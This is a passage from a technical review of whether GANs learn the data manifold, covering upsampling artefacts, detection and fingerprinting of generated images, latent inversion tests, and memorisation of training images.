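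In Issenhuth and colleagues' theory, the best arrangement of latent codes gives each piece of the manifold a wedge of the latent space, with all the wedges meeting at the centre. This holds when the pieces are about equally far apart and outnumber the latent dimensions by at most one. Trained GANs seem to come close to this arrangement. A linear classifier could predict from the latent code alone which digit an MNIST generator would produce, with 90.4% accuracy. When Issenhuth and colleagues made CIFAR-10 generators wider, the classifier's accuracy and the generators' precision rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. GANs thus appear to produce as few images between the pieces as they can, but they can't eliminate them.

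### Later work on the same limit

Salmona and colleagues studied two groups of data that overlap slightly instead of being completely separate. Suppose the data come from two equally likely Gaussians with standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance d apart. To match this distribution exactly, a generator needs a slope of at least

σ exp(d²/(8σ²))

For σ = 1 and centres at −3 and +3, the slope must be at least 90. For centres at −10 and +10, it must be at least 5 × 10²¹, which no practical network could reach. The slopes are this large because the strict density claim requires the generator to make in-between points exactly as rarely as they occur in the data. A generator allowed to put 1% of its outputs in the middle needs a far smaller slope.

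In an experiment with two groups of data centred at −10 and +10, a GAN avoided the space between them but left out parts of the real distribution. With its generator's slope limited to 1, it produced only one of the two groups. With higher limits it began to produce both, but training became less stable. A diffusion model reproduced both groups, probably because its many gentle steps combine into a very steep function.

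Researchers have since found the same problem in newer generators that, like GANs, turn noise into an example in a single step. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Start Where the Data Are*, tested them on the angles between neighbouring parts of a protein chain. Some combinations of angles are almost impossible because atoms would collide, so the gaps are known in advance. A standard one-step generator produced angles outside the normal range 12.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 0.55% by replacing the uniform noise with a mixture of clusters fitted to the data, and pairing each training example with noise from its own cluster. GAN training does not pair noise with examples, so only the change of noise carries over directly. In one of their tests, that change alone achieved little.

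The other option is a discontinuous generator. Fall, Diop and Daoudi (2026), in *Morphological Flow Matching*, trained one on eight separate clusters of points. Its outputs were almost as close to the data as a second sample of real data would be, while the continuous one-step generators they compared it with either left bridges of points between the clusters or collapsed to the centre. On CIFAR-10, however, its FID was 31.3, while R3GAN, which is continuous, reaches 1.96, so removing the bridges is not enough to generate good images.

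### Faces and ImageNet

Portrait photographs plausibly form one connected piece, or nearly so, because one can imagine turning any face into any other by gradually changing its shape, skin, hair and lighting, with a realistic face at every step. Salmona and colleagues suggest that GANs' success on CelebA may be a sign that faces do not fall into well-separated groups. But this inference relies on the GANs' success, so it can't also explain it. There may also be small gaps. For example, turning a bare face into one with glasses may require passing through half-formed glasses that no photograph would show.

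The argument about gaps therefore gives little reason to expect GANs to fail on faces. The triangle experiment also suggests that a GAN can learn a connected manifold, but the triangle manifold has only six dimensions and is much simpler than the manifold of faces.

ImageNet is more likely to have gaps, because its categories range from birds to vehicles. Category labels solve part of the problem, since a generator that produces a separate set of images for each category, such as BigGAN or StyleGAN-XL, need not produce anything between a bird and a car. In 2022, Salmona and colleagues knew of no GAN or similar model that could match a diffusion model on ImageNet without labels.

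Labels do not help with gaps inside a category. Tanielian and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's "bubble" category, whose photographs show bubbles in many different settings. When they sorted BigGAN's bubble images by the size of the Jacobian, the malformed ones were concentrated among those with the largest Jacobians. Their method rejects images with large Jacobians, whereas BigGAN's usual way of improving quality is to draw codes only from near the centre of the latent space. Rejection could do better for bubbles and house finches, which vary a lot, while the usual method worked particularly well for parachutes, which vary less.

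## Do generated images lie on the manifold of real images?

Even very good GANs leave systematic errors in their images that software can detect, so the images almost certainly do not lie exactly on the manifold of real photographs. But these errors can be far too small for people to see, so whether the images count as lying on the manifold depends on how much error one allows.

### Can people tell the difference?

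Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people 80 photographs of faces and 80 StyleGAN3 faces, one at a time, and asked whether each was real. Two groups with ordinary ability and no training identified only 30% and 31% of the generated faces as fake. Overall they did worse than guessing, because they judged generated faces to be real more often than photographs. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, identified 41%. Other participants first spent about five minutes learning typical faults, such as strange hairlines or a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and did significantly better.

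Judged by eye, these faces satisfy the sample claim well. StyleGAN3's output as a whole may do worse, because Gray and colleagues selected the faces and left out any with hats, glasses or hands over the face. They also mention earlier research suggesting that generated faces convince people because they are closer to the average face than real ones are. If so, the GAN does well on samples partly because it makes average-looking faces too often, which is a failure on density.

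### Upsampling and fine detail

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness with different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as hair. The power spectrum gives the strength of each frequency. In natural images, each doubling of the frequency cuts the power to roughly a quarter. GANs have long had trouble matching this pattern. *Statistics of Deep Generated Images* (2017) found spikes in the average spectrum of generated images that the training images lacked.

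The main suspected cause is upsampling. A generator starts with a small grid of numbers and repeatedly doubles its width and height. One method, zero insertion, puts a zero after every value, so a row of 4, 4, 4 becomes 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0. A filter then replaces each value with a weighted sum of itself and its two neighbours. If the weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, every value becomes 4. If they are 0.4, 1 and 0.4, the row alternates between 4 and 3.2, which in two dimensions produces a checkerboard. Other generators fill the gaps by copying the nearest value or averaging the neighbours (bilinear upsampling), which avoids the checkerboard but produces little fine detail.

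Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, looked for such patterns in images from many generators, including BigGAN, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and several diffusion models. They removed each image's visible content with a denoising filter, then averaged what remained across 1,000 images per generator. Every generator left artefacts, though the spectral peaks were weaker for some recent ones. The patterns also matched the upsampling, repeating every 4 pixels in diffusion models that enlarge a small grid by a factor of 4, and every 8 pixels in a model with a factor of 8.

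Some patterns in generated images come from the training data. Corvi and colleagues found that diffusion models trained on compressed bedroom photographs reproduced the 8-by-8 grid that JPEG compression leaves. This brings their images closer to the data manifold, because the grid is part of the training images. Compression can also hide a generator's own pattern completely, so a detector that works on images straight from the generator may fail on images compressed by social media sites.

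### Can a small design change fix the spectrum?

*Image Generation Models* (2026) describes work by Durall and colleagues, who found that the common upsampling methods distort the spectrum. In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) showed that errors at the highest frequencies are not inherent to GANs, contrary to what some researchers had concluded. They trained DCGAN and two GANs with the same architecture but different loss functions on CelebA faces, and changed only the last upsampling step. Every version that inserted zeros had too much power at the highest frequencies. Of the 24 versions that copied or averaged values instead, 22 avoided the problem, with similar FID. Images from these versions also easily fooled a detector that relied on the spectrum.

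Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared the spectra by eye, and only as averages over thousands of images. A GAN that has learned the distribution would produce matching average spectra, but a match is weak evidence that any single image is on the manifold. Very different images can have the same spectrum once all directions in the image are averaged together.

*S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that newer generators have reduced the patterns typical of early GANs. *EviDet* (2026) reports that upsampling still leaves local traces in both GAN and diffusion images, although a detector that looks for one fixed pattern gets worse as generators change.

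### Is the generator or the discriminator at fault?

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested the generator and discriminator separately in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*. They paired ten images with ten random latent codes and trained the generator, without a discriminator, to reproduce each image from its code. They used small photographs of faces and artificial images with two equally strong groups of frequencies, one low and one high.

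On the artificial images, bilinear upsampling had a typical pixel error of about 9% of the brightness range, compared with about 1% for zero insertion. On faces, which have little power at high frequencies, the errors were about 1.8% and 0.8% respectively. Zero insertion left a checkerboard pattern, but an extra penalty for errors in the logarithm of the spectrum removed it. The filters can therefore correct the pattern if training penalizes it, so upsampling alone does not explain the errors.

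Schwarz and colleagues tested the discriminator by replacing the generator with ten images whose pixels were trained directly, so any remaining error had to come from the discriminator's training signal. On the artificial images, high and low frequencies improved at about the same speed, so high frequencies are not inherently harder to detect. The discriminator gave a poor training signal for frequencies with little power, which in photographs are mostly the high ones. Shrinking the image inside the discriminator, as nearly all designs do, added further artefacts. On faces, the typical error was about 5.3% with the best shrinking method and about 3.9% without shrinking.

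They then turned to StyleGAN2, which uses bilinear upsampling and so should not have too much power at high frequencies, but does. They trained a simple classifier on a few numbers per image that describe how quickly power falls over the top quarter of frequencies. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. They also trained StyleGAN2 further with a second discriminator that judged only the spectrum:

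| Photographs | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, second discriminator | FID, original | FID, second discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, 256 pixels | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs, 512 pixels | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| FFHQ faces, 1,024 pixels | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The second discriminator made the generated images harder to detect, though only slightly for faces, and it worsened FID each time. An FID of 2.8 is very good, yet a few measurements of fine detail were enough to detect almost every generated face. The Inception features used to compute FID evidently do not capture this difference.

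### Artefacts and fingerprints

Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *ManiFPT*, define such errors in terms of the manifold. If x* is the point on the data manifold M closest to a generated image x, the *artefact* of x is

a(x) = x − x*

The *fingerprint* of a generator is the set of artefacts of all the images it can make. In the circle example, every artefact of generator B is a vector of length 0.1 pointing outwards, so its fingerprint is a circle of radius 0.1. The fingerprints of A and C contain only the zero vector, because all their outputs are on the data circle.

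They prove that a fingerprint contains only zero exactly when precision is 1. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since both conditions mean that every generated image is in the support of the real ones. Swapping the real and generated images gives the same result for recall, and if both fingerprints contain only zero, the supports are equal. A fingerprint does not show that generator A misses half the data or that generator C has the wrong frequencies.

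The true manifold is unknown, so Song and colleagues substituted the generator's training images and took x* to be the nearest one. They measured distance between pixels, between Fourier transforms, and between features from each of two image networks. They then trained a classifier to identify the source of an image from its artefact. Each of their four datasets contained real images and 100,000 images from each of at least eight generators, including GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models, all trained on the same photographs.

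Song and Itti (2025), in *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models*, replaced the nearest image with a kind of average of several nearby images. An ordinary average of points on a curved surface usually falls off the surface. The average of three points on the unit circle at 0°, 10° and 20°, for instance, lies about 0.01 inside the circle. They therefore trained a variational autoencoder on the real images and measured the length of a path between latent codes by how much the decoded image changes along it. Their average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the neighbours along such paths. In the circle example, where paths follow the circle, this is the point at 10°.

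These are the best accuracies for each method:

| Training photographs | Best earlier method | Nearest image | Average of several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.2% | 72.0% | 78.2% |
| CelebA | 63.1% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| CelebA-HQ | 61.1% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| FFHQ | 64.2% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

Random guessing would be right about one time in nine at best. The curved geometry clearly helped on CIFAR-10 but made a difference of at most one percentage point elsewhere. Song and colleagues also grouped the artefacts by similarity. The groups matched the generators' upsampling type and loss function most closely, which fits the findings on the spectrum.

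### Unseen photographs have artefacts too

Distance to the nearest training image is a poor substitute for distance to the manifold. If the training set is ten evenly spaced points on the circle, a new real point can be up to 0.31 from the nearest training point and still lie exactly on the manifold. Generator B's outputs are 0.10 to 0.34 from the nearest training point, so the size of an "artefact" measured this way is weak evidence of whether a point is real.

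More data would hardly help with photographs, because the typical gap between neighbours on a manifold of dimension d halves only when the number of images grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. For d = 26, one of Pope and colleagues' estimates for both CIFAR-10 and CelebA, that is a factor of 67 million. The distance from a generated face to the nearest real one is therefore mostly the difference between two people's faces, which hides any error by the generator.

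The obvious control is to compare the artefacts of generated images with those of photographs outside the reference set. Neither Song and colleagues nor Song and Itti report this comparison. Both include real images as one of the sources to be identified, but that does not show how large the artefacts of unseen photographs are. If the real images being classified are also in the reference set, each is its own nearest neighbour and has an artefact of zero, which would make real images trivial to recognise.

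Their accuracies are still evidence about the density claim. If two generators had both learned the data distribution exactly, no classifier could tell their images apart, so at most one of any two distinguishable generators can have learned it exactly. The accuracies don't settle the sample claim, because two generators can be easy to tell apart even when all their outputs lie on the data manifold. For example, one might make the upper half of the circle and the other the lower half.

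### A detector built from natural images

In *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) do use unseen photographs as a comparison. They assume that flipping a photograph, slightly changing its colours or blurring it a little moves it along the manifold, so the result still looks natural. DINOv2 learned from natural images to give nearly the same features before and after such changes. Its features should change more for an image off the manifold. Their detector, which needs no training on generated images, applies 20 random changes to an image and measures how much the features change. A second version trains an additional network on natural images and images from ProGAN, an older GAN, to increase the difference between the two kinds.

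They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random generated image gets a more suspicious score than a random photograph. Guessing gives 50%. On ImageNet the results were:

| Generator | Type | AUROC, no extra training | AUROC, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 92.2% | 98.5% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 88.9% | 92.7% |
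| ADM with guidance | Diffusion | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 78.9% | 88.9% |
| DiT | Diffusion | 75.3% | 85.9% |

The GANs, even StyleGAN-XL with its excellent FID, were easier to detect than the diffusion models. Training on ProGAN images may favour the detection of other GANs, but the gap also appears without it. On bedroom photographs, however, the version without extra training scored higher for the diffusion model DDPM (87.7%) than for StyleGAN (84.1%).

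The manifold explanation is less secure than these figures. The average AUROC on ImageNet was 87.1% with the version of DINOv2 in the table, but 62.8% with the smallest version on the same images. It also fell to 77.4% with random rotations of up to 45 degrees, which DINOv2 had not been trained on, even though a rotated photograph is still a photograph. The score therefore depends heavily on which changes the network learned to ignore, and does not measure distance from the manifold. Zhang and colleagues call the deviation "often subtle", and their detector misclassified some very realistic generated images as photographs.

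### What does detection prove?

Detection proves that two distributions differ, which can happen even if every generated image is on the manifold. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + T) / 2

where T is the total variation distance, the share of probability one would have to move to make the distributions equal. Generator C puts 90% of its outputs on a quarter of the circle that holds 25% of the data, so T is 0.65 and a classifier could reach 82.5%. None of C's outputs is off the circle. An AUROC of 92% could likewise come partly from a GAN making some kinds of image too often.

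That explanation becomes less convincing as accuracy approaches 100%. An accuracy of 99% requires T to be at least 0.98. If StyleGAN2's faces were all on the manifold, at least 98% of them would have to come from a region that contains at most 2% of real faces. These figures are approximate because the test used only about 200 images. Still, a slight shift off the manifold is a more plausible explanation, especially since upsampling and weak guidance from the discriminator could cause one.

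But a classifier can detect generated images perfectly even when the shift is small. It could separate generator B from the data perfectly whether B's radius were 1.1 or 1.001. Suppose a GAN adds a checkerboard that raises or lowers each of an image's 196,608 values by 0.001, which is a tenth of the sensor noise assumed earlier and too little for a person to see. The checkerboard moves the image by only 0.44, while the noise moves it by 4.4. A program that looks for the checkerboard can add up its effect over all the values, which gives about 197. Noise typically contributes only 4.4 to the same sum, so the pattern is easy to detect unless the scene itself contains a similar one.

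With a tolerance larger than the sensor noise, this image would count as on the manifold. The sample claim can therefore hold approximately even for a GAN whose images a computer always identifies as generated. The best evidence that it holds to the human eye comes from selected faces, and even by that standard it fails for malformed images, such as those that fall between separate pieces of the data. Precision scores can also be high despite pixel errors, because they compare classifier features. If the tolerance is smaller than the regular errors, the claim fails for every GAN that Corvi and colleagues examined.

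## Can a GAN reproduce the images it was trained on?

A GAN can reproduce a few of its training images, but the strong GANs that researchers have tested can't reproduce most of theirs. For a photograph of a bird, the closest output researchers can find is typically a realistic picture of a different bird. The errors are roughly ten times as large as sensor noise would cause, so the coverage claim fails for these GANs even if we allow errors several times larger than the noise.

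A GAN might reproduce its training images only because it has memorised them, so some researchers also test whether it can reproduce real images that it was not trained on.

### How inversion works

To find out whether an image x lies on the generator manifold, researchers use inversion, which means searching for the code z that makes this squared distance as small as possible:

‖G(z) − x‖²

There are far too many codes to try them all, so the search uses gradient descent. It starts from some code z, generates the image and compares it with x. The gradient

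2 J(z)ᵀ (G(z) − x)

gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, where J(z) is the generator's Jacobian. The search takes a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this, usually hundreds of times. The distance that remains at the end is the reconstruction error.

The search can get stuck at a code that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Generator A in the circle example turns a number z between 0 and 1 into the point at 180z degrees. If we search for a real point at 350 degrees, the closest output is at 0 degrees, only 0.17 away, and most starting codes lead there. But if the search starts above z = 0.944, small steps towards z = 1 reduce the error, so the search ends at the other end of the half-circle, 1.99 away. About 5.6% of random starts fail this way. If we start twice and keep the better result, the risk falls to 0.3%.

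Inversion can therefore overestimate the distance to the manifold but never underestimate it. A large error may mean that no code reproduces the image well, or that the search failed to find one that does. To tell which, researchers also invert images that the GAN generated. Each of these has a code that reproduces it exactly, so if the search recovers them but not the real images, the generator probably can't produce those.

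### Training images and unseen images

In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019), Webster, Rabin and colleagues used inversion to check whether generators memorise. They trained three GANs on 26,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ, then inverted both these portraits and others they had kept back. The three were DCGAN; the progressive GAN, which starts with tiny images and adds layers for finer detail during training; and a GAN which they call MESCH, which penalises the discriminator's slope. They also trained DCGANs on other collections.

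For comparison, other generators were trained with GLO, a method that has no discriminator. GLO gives each training image a fixed random code and trains the network to turn each code into its image, so it directly rewards memorisation.

These are the median squared errors for some of their generators:

| Generator | Training images | Unseen images | Generated images | Slightly distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
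| Progressive GAN, faces | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 0.0178 | 0.0465 |
| MESCH, faces | 0.0340 | 0.0343 | 0.0177 | 0.0463 |
| DCGAN, faces | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 0.0037 | 0.0569 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.0013 | not given |
| DCGAN, towers | 0.0796 | 0.0807 | 0.0149 | 0.0731 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 0.0706 | 0.0710 | 0.0703 | 0.0709 |
| GLO, 128 faces | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 0.0001 | 0.0093 |
| GLO, 26,000 faces | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 0.0004 | 0.0044 |

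A generator that has memorised its training images should reproduce them much better than unseen ones. GLO did so when it was trained on only 128 faces, with errors 33 times as large on unseen faces. The GANs showed no such gap. The progressive GAN's median error was only 2% higher on unseen faces, and a difference of this kind could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

A generator that has learned the data manifold should reproduce real images about as well as its own. The GANs did not do this either. DCGAN's error was 13 times as large on training faces as on generated ones, and about 176 times as large on CIFAR-10. The progressive GAN's error was less than twice as large on training faces, but the search also recovered its generated images less accurately. Their median error was 0.0178, and Webster and colleagues counted anything below 0.025 as an exact recovery, so the search may also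 have added to the error on real faces. The bedroom results are not evidence about coverage, because the search did as badly on generated bedrooms as on real ones.

The GANs trained on faces came closer to real faces than to distorted ones. For the progressive GAN, slight distortion raised the error by 40%, so its manifold passes nearer to the real faces, though it contains neither the real faces nor the distorted ones.

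The GLO generator trained on 26,000 faces had the same architecture as DCGAN, but its error on unseen faces was about eleven times smaller. With this many faces, it no longer memorised noticeably. The architecture can therefore come much closer to real faces than it did with adversarial training, which helps to explain the GANs' errors. But GLO reproduced distorted faces just as well as real ones, so its manifold also passes close to damaged images.

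### Inverting stronger GANs

Friedman and Weiss ran the same kind of test on GANs with much better scores. They used StyleGAN-XL, ReACGAN and versions of BigGAN for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and StyleGAN2-ADA for AFHQ, a collection of animal faces. All these GANs make highly realistic images and appear to match the variety of their training data.

Their search was also more thorough. For each target image, they generated about 500 random images and started from the code of the one closest to the target. They then ran 500 to 750 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts its step size as it runs. They repeated the whole process about four times and kept the best result.

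The GANs reproduced their own generated images almost exactly. Their errors on training images were generally about ten times as large, and for every GAN, the errors on training images had a different distribution from the errors on generated images. When StyleGAN-XL had to reproduce training photographs of birds, it produced realistic images with a similar overall layout but different birds.

For a later experiment on probabilities, Friedman and Weiss also calculated the average squared error on training images. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, the square root gives the typical error in each value:

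| GAN | Images | FID | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 0.008 | 9% |
| StyleGAN-XL | CIFAR-10 | 1.88 | 0.018 | 13% |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 8.54 | 0.012 | 11% |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 1.94 | 0.021 | 14% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | AFHQ | 3.55 for cats, 7.4 for dogs | 0.019 | 14% |

StyleGAN-XL has a much better FID than BigGAN on both collections but reproduces the training images less accurately, so a good FID doesn't mean that a GAN can reproduce individual images well. StyleGAN-XL's shorter latent code may partly explain its lower accuracy on ImageNet, since the search can adjust only 64 numbers, compared with 128 for BigGAN.

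### Did the search fail?

Some inversion searches fail even when a good code exists. With a single start, Webster and colleagues found a plausible match for only 67% of the images generated by MESCH and 68% of its training images. With ten restarts, the figures rose to 96% and 98%. But they also trained a progressive GAN on bedroom photographs from LSUN, a large collection of scene images, and could not exactly recover any of the images it generated. They left such generators out of their analysis because a search that cannot find images known to be on the manifold cannot show whether other images are on it.

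How hard it is to find a code that reproduces an image depends on how smoothly the image changes with the code. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, compares this search on StyleGAN2 and the original StyleGAN, using faces and cars. For images the original StyleGAN had generated, the search often produced different backgrounds, even though a matching code had to exist. StyleGAN2 is trained with a penalty that makes the image change more evenly as the code changes, and the search reproduced its generated images almost perfectly. Reconstructions of its training photographs still differed clearly from the photographs.

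The search by Friedman and Weiss also passed its control. It frequently reproduced images of a single colour too, which look nothing like typical outputs of these GANs. This weakens the objection that the typical codes behind generated images may be easier to find than the code of an unusual photograph, though plain images may be easy to find for other reasons.

In Lucic and colleagues' experiment, inversion also succeeded on unseen triangles, which the generator had not made, so the failure on photographs is not a general limit of the method.

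### Objects that GANs leave out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, made the search easier. Ordinary inversion failed on their 15-layer progressive GAN, even for images the GAN had generated. They split the generator into its early layers, which turn the code z into a grid of numbers r, and its later layers, which turn r into an image. Then they searched for the best r instead of the best z.

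The later layers can make every image that the whole generator can, because every code z produces some grid r. They can also make other images, from grids that no code produces. So if no r gives a particular photograph, no z does either, but an r that does give it may have no matching z.

To find a starting point, they trained a second network to run the generator backwards, one layer at a time. The search then adjusted the output of each early layer, with a penalty for large changes. This recovered generated images with over 99% accuracy. The search should therefore reproduce a real photograph almost perfectly if the photograph is on the generator manifold, unless it is much harder to find than the generated images in the test.

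When Bau and colleagues used GANs to reproduce photographs, they found objects missing from the results, both for training photographs and for photographs held back from training. A generator trained on churches left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence. It filled the space as though the objects had never been there, rather than drawing them badly or replacing them with noise.

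This also explains how a GAN can omit something and still make realistic images. A church without people in front of it is a plausible photograph, so the discriminator cannot reject it from that image alone. It could only detect the omission across the whole distribution, where too few of the generated churches have people.

Bau and colleagues also measured that fault, using a network that labels each pixel with one of 336 kinds of object to compare 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. The church generator made too few people, cars and fences. To summarise the differences, they applied the FID formula to the area each kind of object covers. For bedrooms, the distance from real images was 428.4 for an early Wasserstein GAN, 85.2 for the progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. The distance between two random samples of real bedrooms was 5.57, so StyleGAN came fairly close, but it still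 made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

These counts are evidence about density rather than coverage, since a generator might be able to make people but rarely do so. The failed reconstructions are the evidence about coverage. Bau and colleagues did not report reconstructions for StyleGAN, so we can't infer from its better counts whether it can reproduce individual photographs.

### Photographs in an expanded latent space

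StyleGAN users can reproduce photographs closely by searching a much larger space than the one the GAN samples from, so their success doesn't necessarily contradict these results.

StyleGAN has two latent spaces, Z and W. Z contains the random codes z, and a mapping network turns each z into a style code w in W. This network has eight layers, according to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025). In the original StyleGAN, z and w each have 512 numbers. To make an image, the generator feeds the same w to each of its 18 layers.

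Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, could not get reasonable results by searching Z or W directly. They instead searched an expanded space, W+, in which each layer has its own style code, for a total of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. For each image, they ran 5,000 steps to minimize an error that combines pixel differences with differences in a classifier's features. The result for a portrait of Barack Obama was a faithful, slightly smoothed copy.

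The method also worked on images that no face generator should contain. Abdal and colleagues tested a StyleGAN trained only on faces with 25 images from five categories, and got reasonable copies of cats, dogs, paintings and cars. These are the average errors, using the better of two ways to choose the starting code:

| Image | Error | Relative to faces |
|---|---|---|
| Human face | 0.309 | 1 |
| Cat | 0.740 | 2.4 |
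| Dog | 0.845 | 2.7 |
| Car | 1.269 | 4.1 |
| Painting | 3.451 | 11.2 |

Faces fit best, but the fit also depended on position. A face moved 140 pixels to the right had an error of 0.782, which is higher than the average error for cat images.

#### Why W+ is not the GAN's own manifold

A two-pixel generator shows what the expansion does. Suppose one layer sets the first pixel to the cosine of 360a degrees, and another sets the second pixel to the sine of 360b degrees. The generator always uses the same number z for a and b, so its outputs form the data circle exactly. A search that can choose a and b separately can reach every point in a square that contains the circle, including the circle's centre (at a = 0.25 and b = 0), which the generator never produces.

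The images StyleGAN makes from a single style code form a set with at most 512 dimensions. W+ allows a different code for each of 18 layers, which raises the limit to 9,216. Almost all combinations of 18 different codes have probability zero under ordinary sampling. A good copy of a photograph in W+ therefore proves that the layers can produce it, but not that the GAN can generate it by ordinary sampling. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* rejects W+ for this reason, noting that it can match "arbitrary images that should have no latent representation".

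Even a search in W can leave the generator manifold. In StyleGAN-XL, the 512 style numbers depend on a code of only 64 numbers, so changing the style numbers freely can give a combination that no code produces. Friedman and Weiss searched in Z because the GAN samples its codes from that space.

Still, W+ works partly because of what the GAN has learned. When Abdal and colleagues repeated their test with random weights in the network, the copies were poor, so the extra numbers are not enough without trained layers. They suggest that the early layers produce a face-like structure, and the later layers paint over it until it is unrecognisable. When they moved gradually from the code of one non-face image to that of another, the outlines of human faces appeared in between. Moving between two real faces gave convincing faces throughout.

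Other work has found the same conflict between copying an image closely and staying near the GAN's own codes. In *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding* (2021), a search in StyleGAN2's expanded space reproduced faces closely, but changing the codes no longer changed features such as age sensibly. A restricted search kept these changes sensible but reproduced the faces poorly. A moderate penalty gave acceptable results on both. *Image Inversion* (2025), a survey of such methods, still lists the conflict as an open problem and describes very close copies as "overfitting" the latent space.

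The moderate penalty suggests that many faces have reasonable copies not far outside the GAN's manifold. The difference may not matter to someone editing a photograph, but the coverage claim requires a code that the GAN itself could sample.

### How much of the error is noise?

Photographs contain sensor noise, so even a perfect generator would reproduce them with a small error, just as the best straight line through noisy measurements passes through almost none of them. The usual control, which inverts generated images, is therefore somewhat unfair, because those images lie exactly on the generator manifold. Adding realistic sensor noise to the generated images before inversion would make the control fairer.

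But the noise is too small to explain the results. With the typical noise of 1% assumed earlier, a perfect generator would leave an error of about 1% in each value. The GANs that Friedman and Weiss tested left errors of 9% to 14%. For an image with 196,608 values, an error of 14% corresponds to a distance of about 64, compared with 4.4 for the noise. Many photographs in these collections were also shrunk from larger ones, which lowers the noise further by averaging neighbouring pixels.

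Fine texture could account for more of the error. Suppose a patch of grass consists of thin, alternating stripes with brightness 0.4 and 0.6. If the generator draws the same pattern shifted by one stripe, every value is wrong by 0.2, but no viewer would notice. One could reasonably treat the exact position of each blade of grass as noise, and then a large pixel error wouldn't necessarily mean that the GAN has missed anything important.

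StyleGAN2 allows a test of this explanation because its layers receive both a style code and random noise, which varies details such as the placement of individual hairs. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* describes a search that adjusts both to reconstruct an image. A penalty keeps the noise random, because the search would otherwise encode parts of the image in it. The search measures error with LPIPS, which is less sensitive to small shifts than pixel distance. The reconstructions still differed visibly from the training photographs.

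The content of the errors is even harder to explain as noise or texture. A different bird or a missing person changes what the photograph shows, so these errors fall outside any useful tolerance.

### When GANs copy their training images

The similar errors on training and unseen images show that the GANs had not memorised most of their data, but a median cannot reveal a few copies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a direct search for them. The researchers generated about a million images from each of several models trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many different training images appeared among them as near-copies:

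| Model | Type | FID | Training images copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so StyleGAN-ADA copied 0.3% of them. The true share may be higher, because a larger sample could contain more copies. The GAN satisfies or nearly satisfies the coverage claim for these images, but they are too few to change the general result.

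The diffusion models copied more, even at the same FID. Their training encourages copying more directly, because they learn by restoring training images damaged with noise, while a GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's score. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a diffusion model with enough capacity can reproduce the training set instead of the distribution behind it.

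Some images seem easier to memorise than others. In another test in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a diffusion model copied 1,280 images and a StyleGAN trained on half the data copied 361. The two sets shared 244 images, when about 10 would be expected by chance. This fits Ross and colleagues' idea that memorisation is partly due to the data.

#### Small training sets

GANs copy training images much more often when the training set is small. In *When do GANs replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022) used the normal training procedure to train BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on random subsets of 200 to 30,000 images from datasets of faces, flowers and bedrooms. They then generated 1,024 images from each GAN and counted how many were nearly identical, pixel by pixel, to a training image.

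The GANs trained on the smallest sets made almost exact copies of their training images. The share of copies fell exponentially as the estimated intrinsic dimension of the training set rose. Since that estimate grows with the logarithm of the number of images, this relationship implies that each doubling of the training set divides the share of copies by the same factor.

Feng and colleagues also asked people to rate the images. In three of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, quality was high for small training sets, fell for medium ones and rose again for large ones. They suggest that a medium-sized set has too many images to memorise but too few to reveal the manifold. The other three combinations showed only part of this pattern, perhaps because the range of sizes was too narrow.

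Copying also happens outside experiments designed to produce it. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, inspected the code of the 1,000 best models in a large competition for image generators and found that unintentional memorisation was common.

#### Why don't larger GANs copy more?

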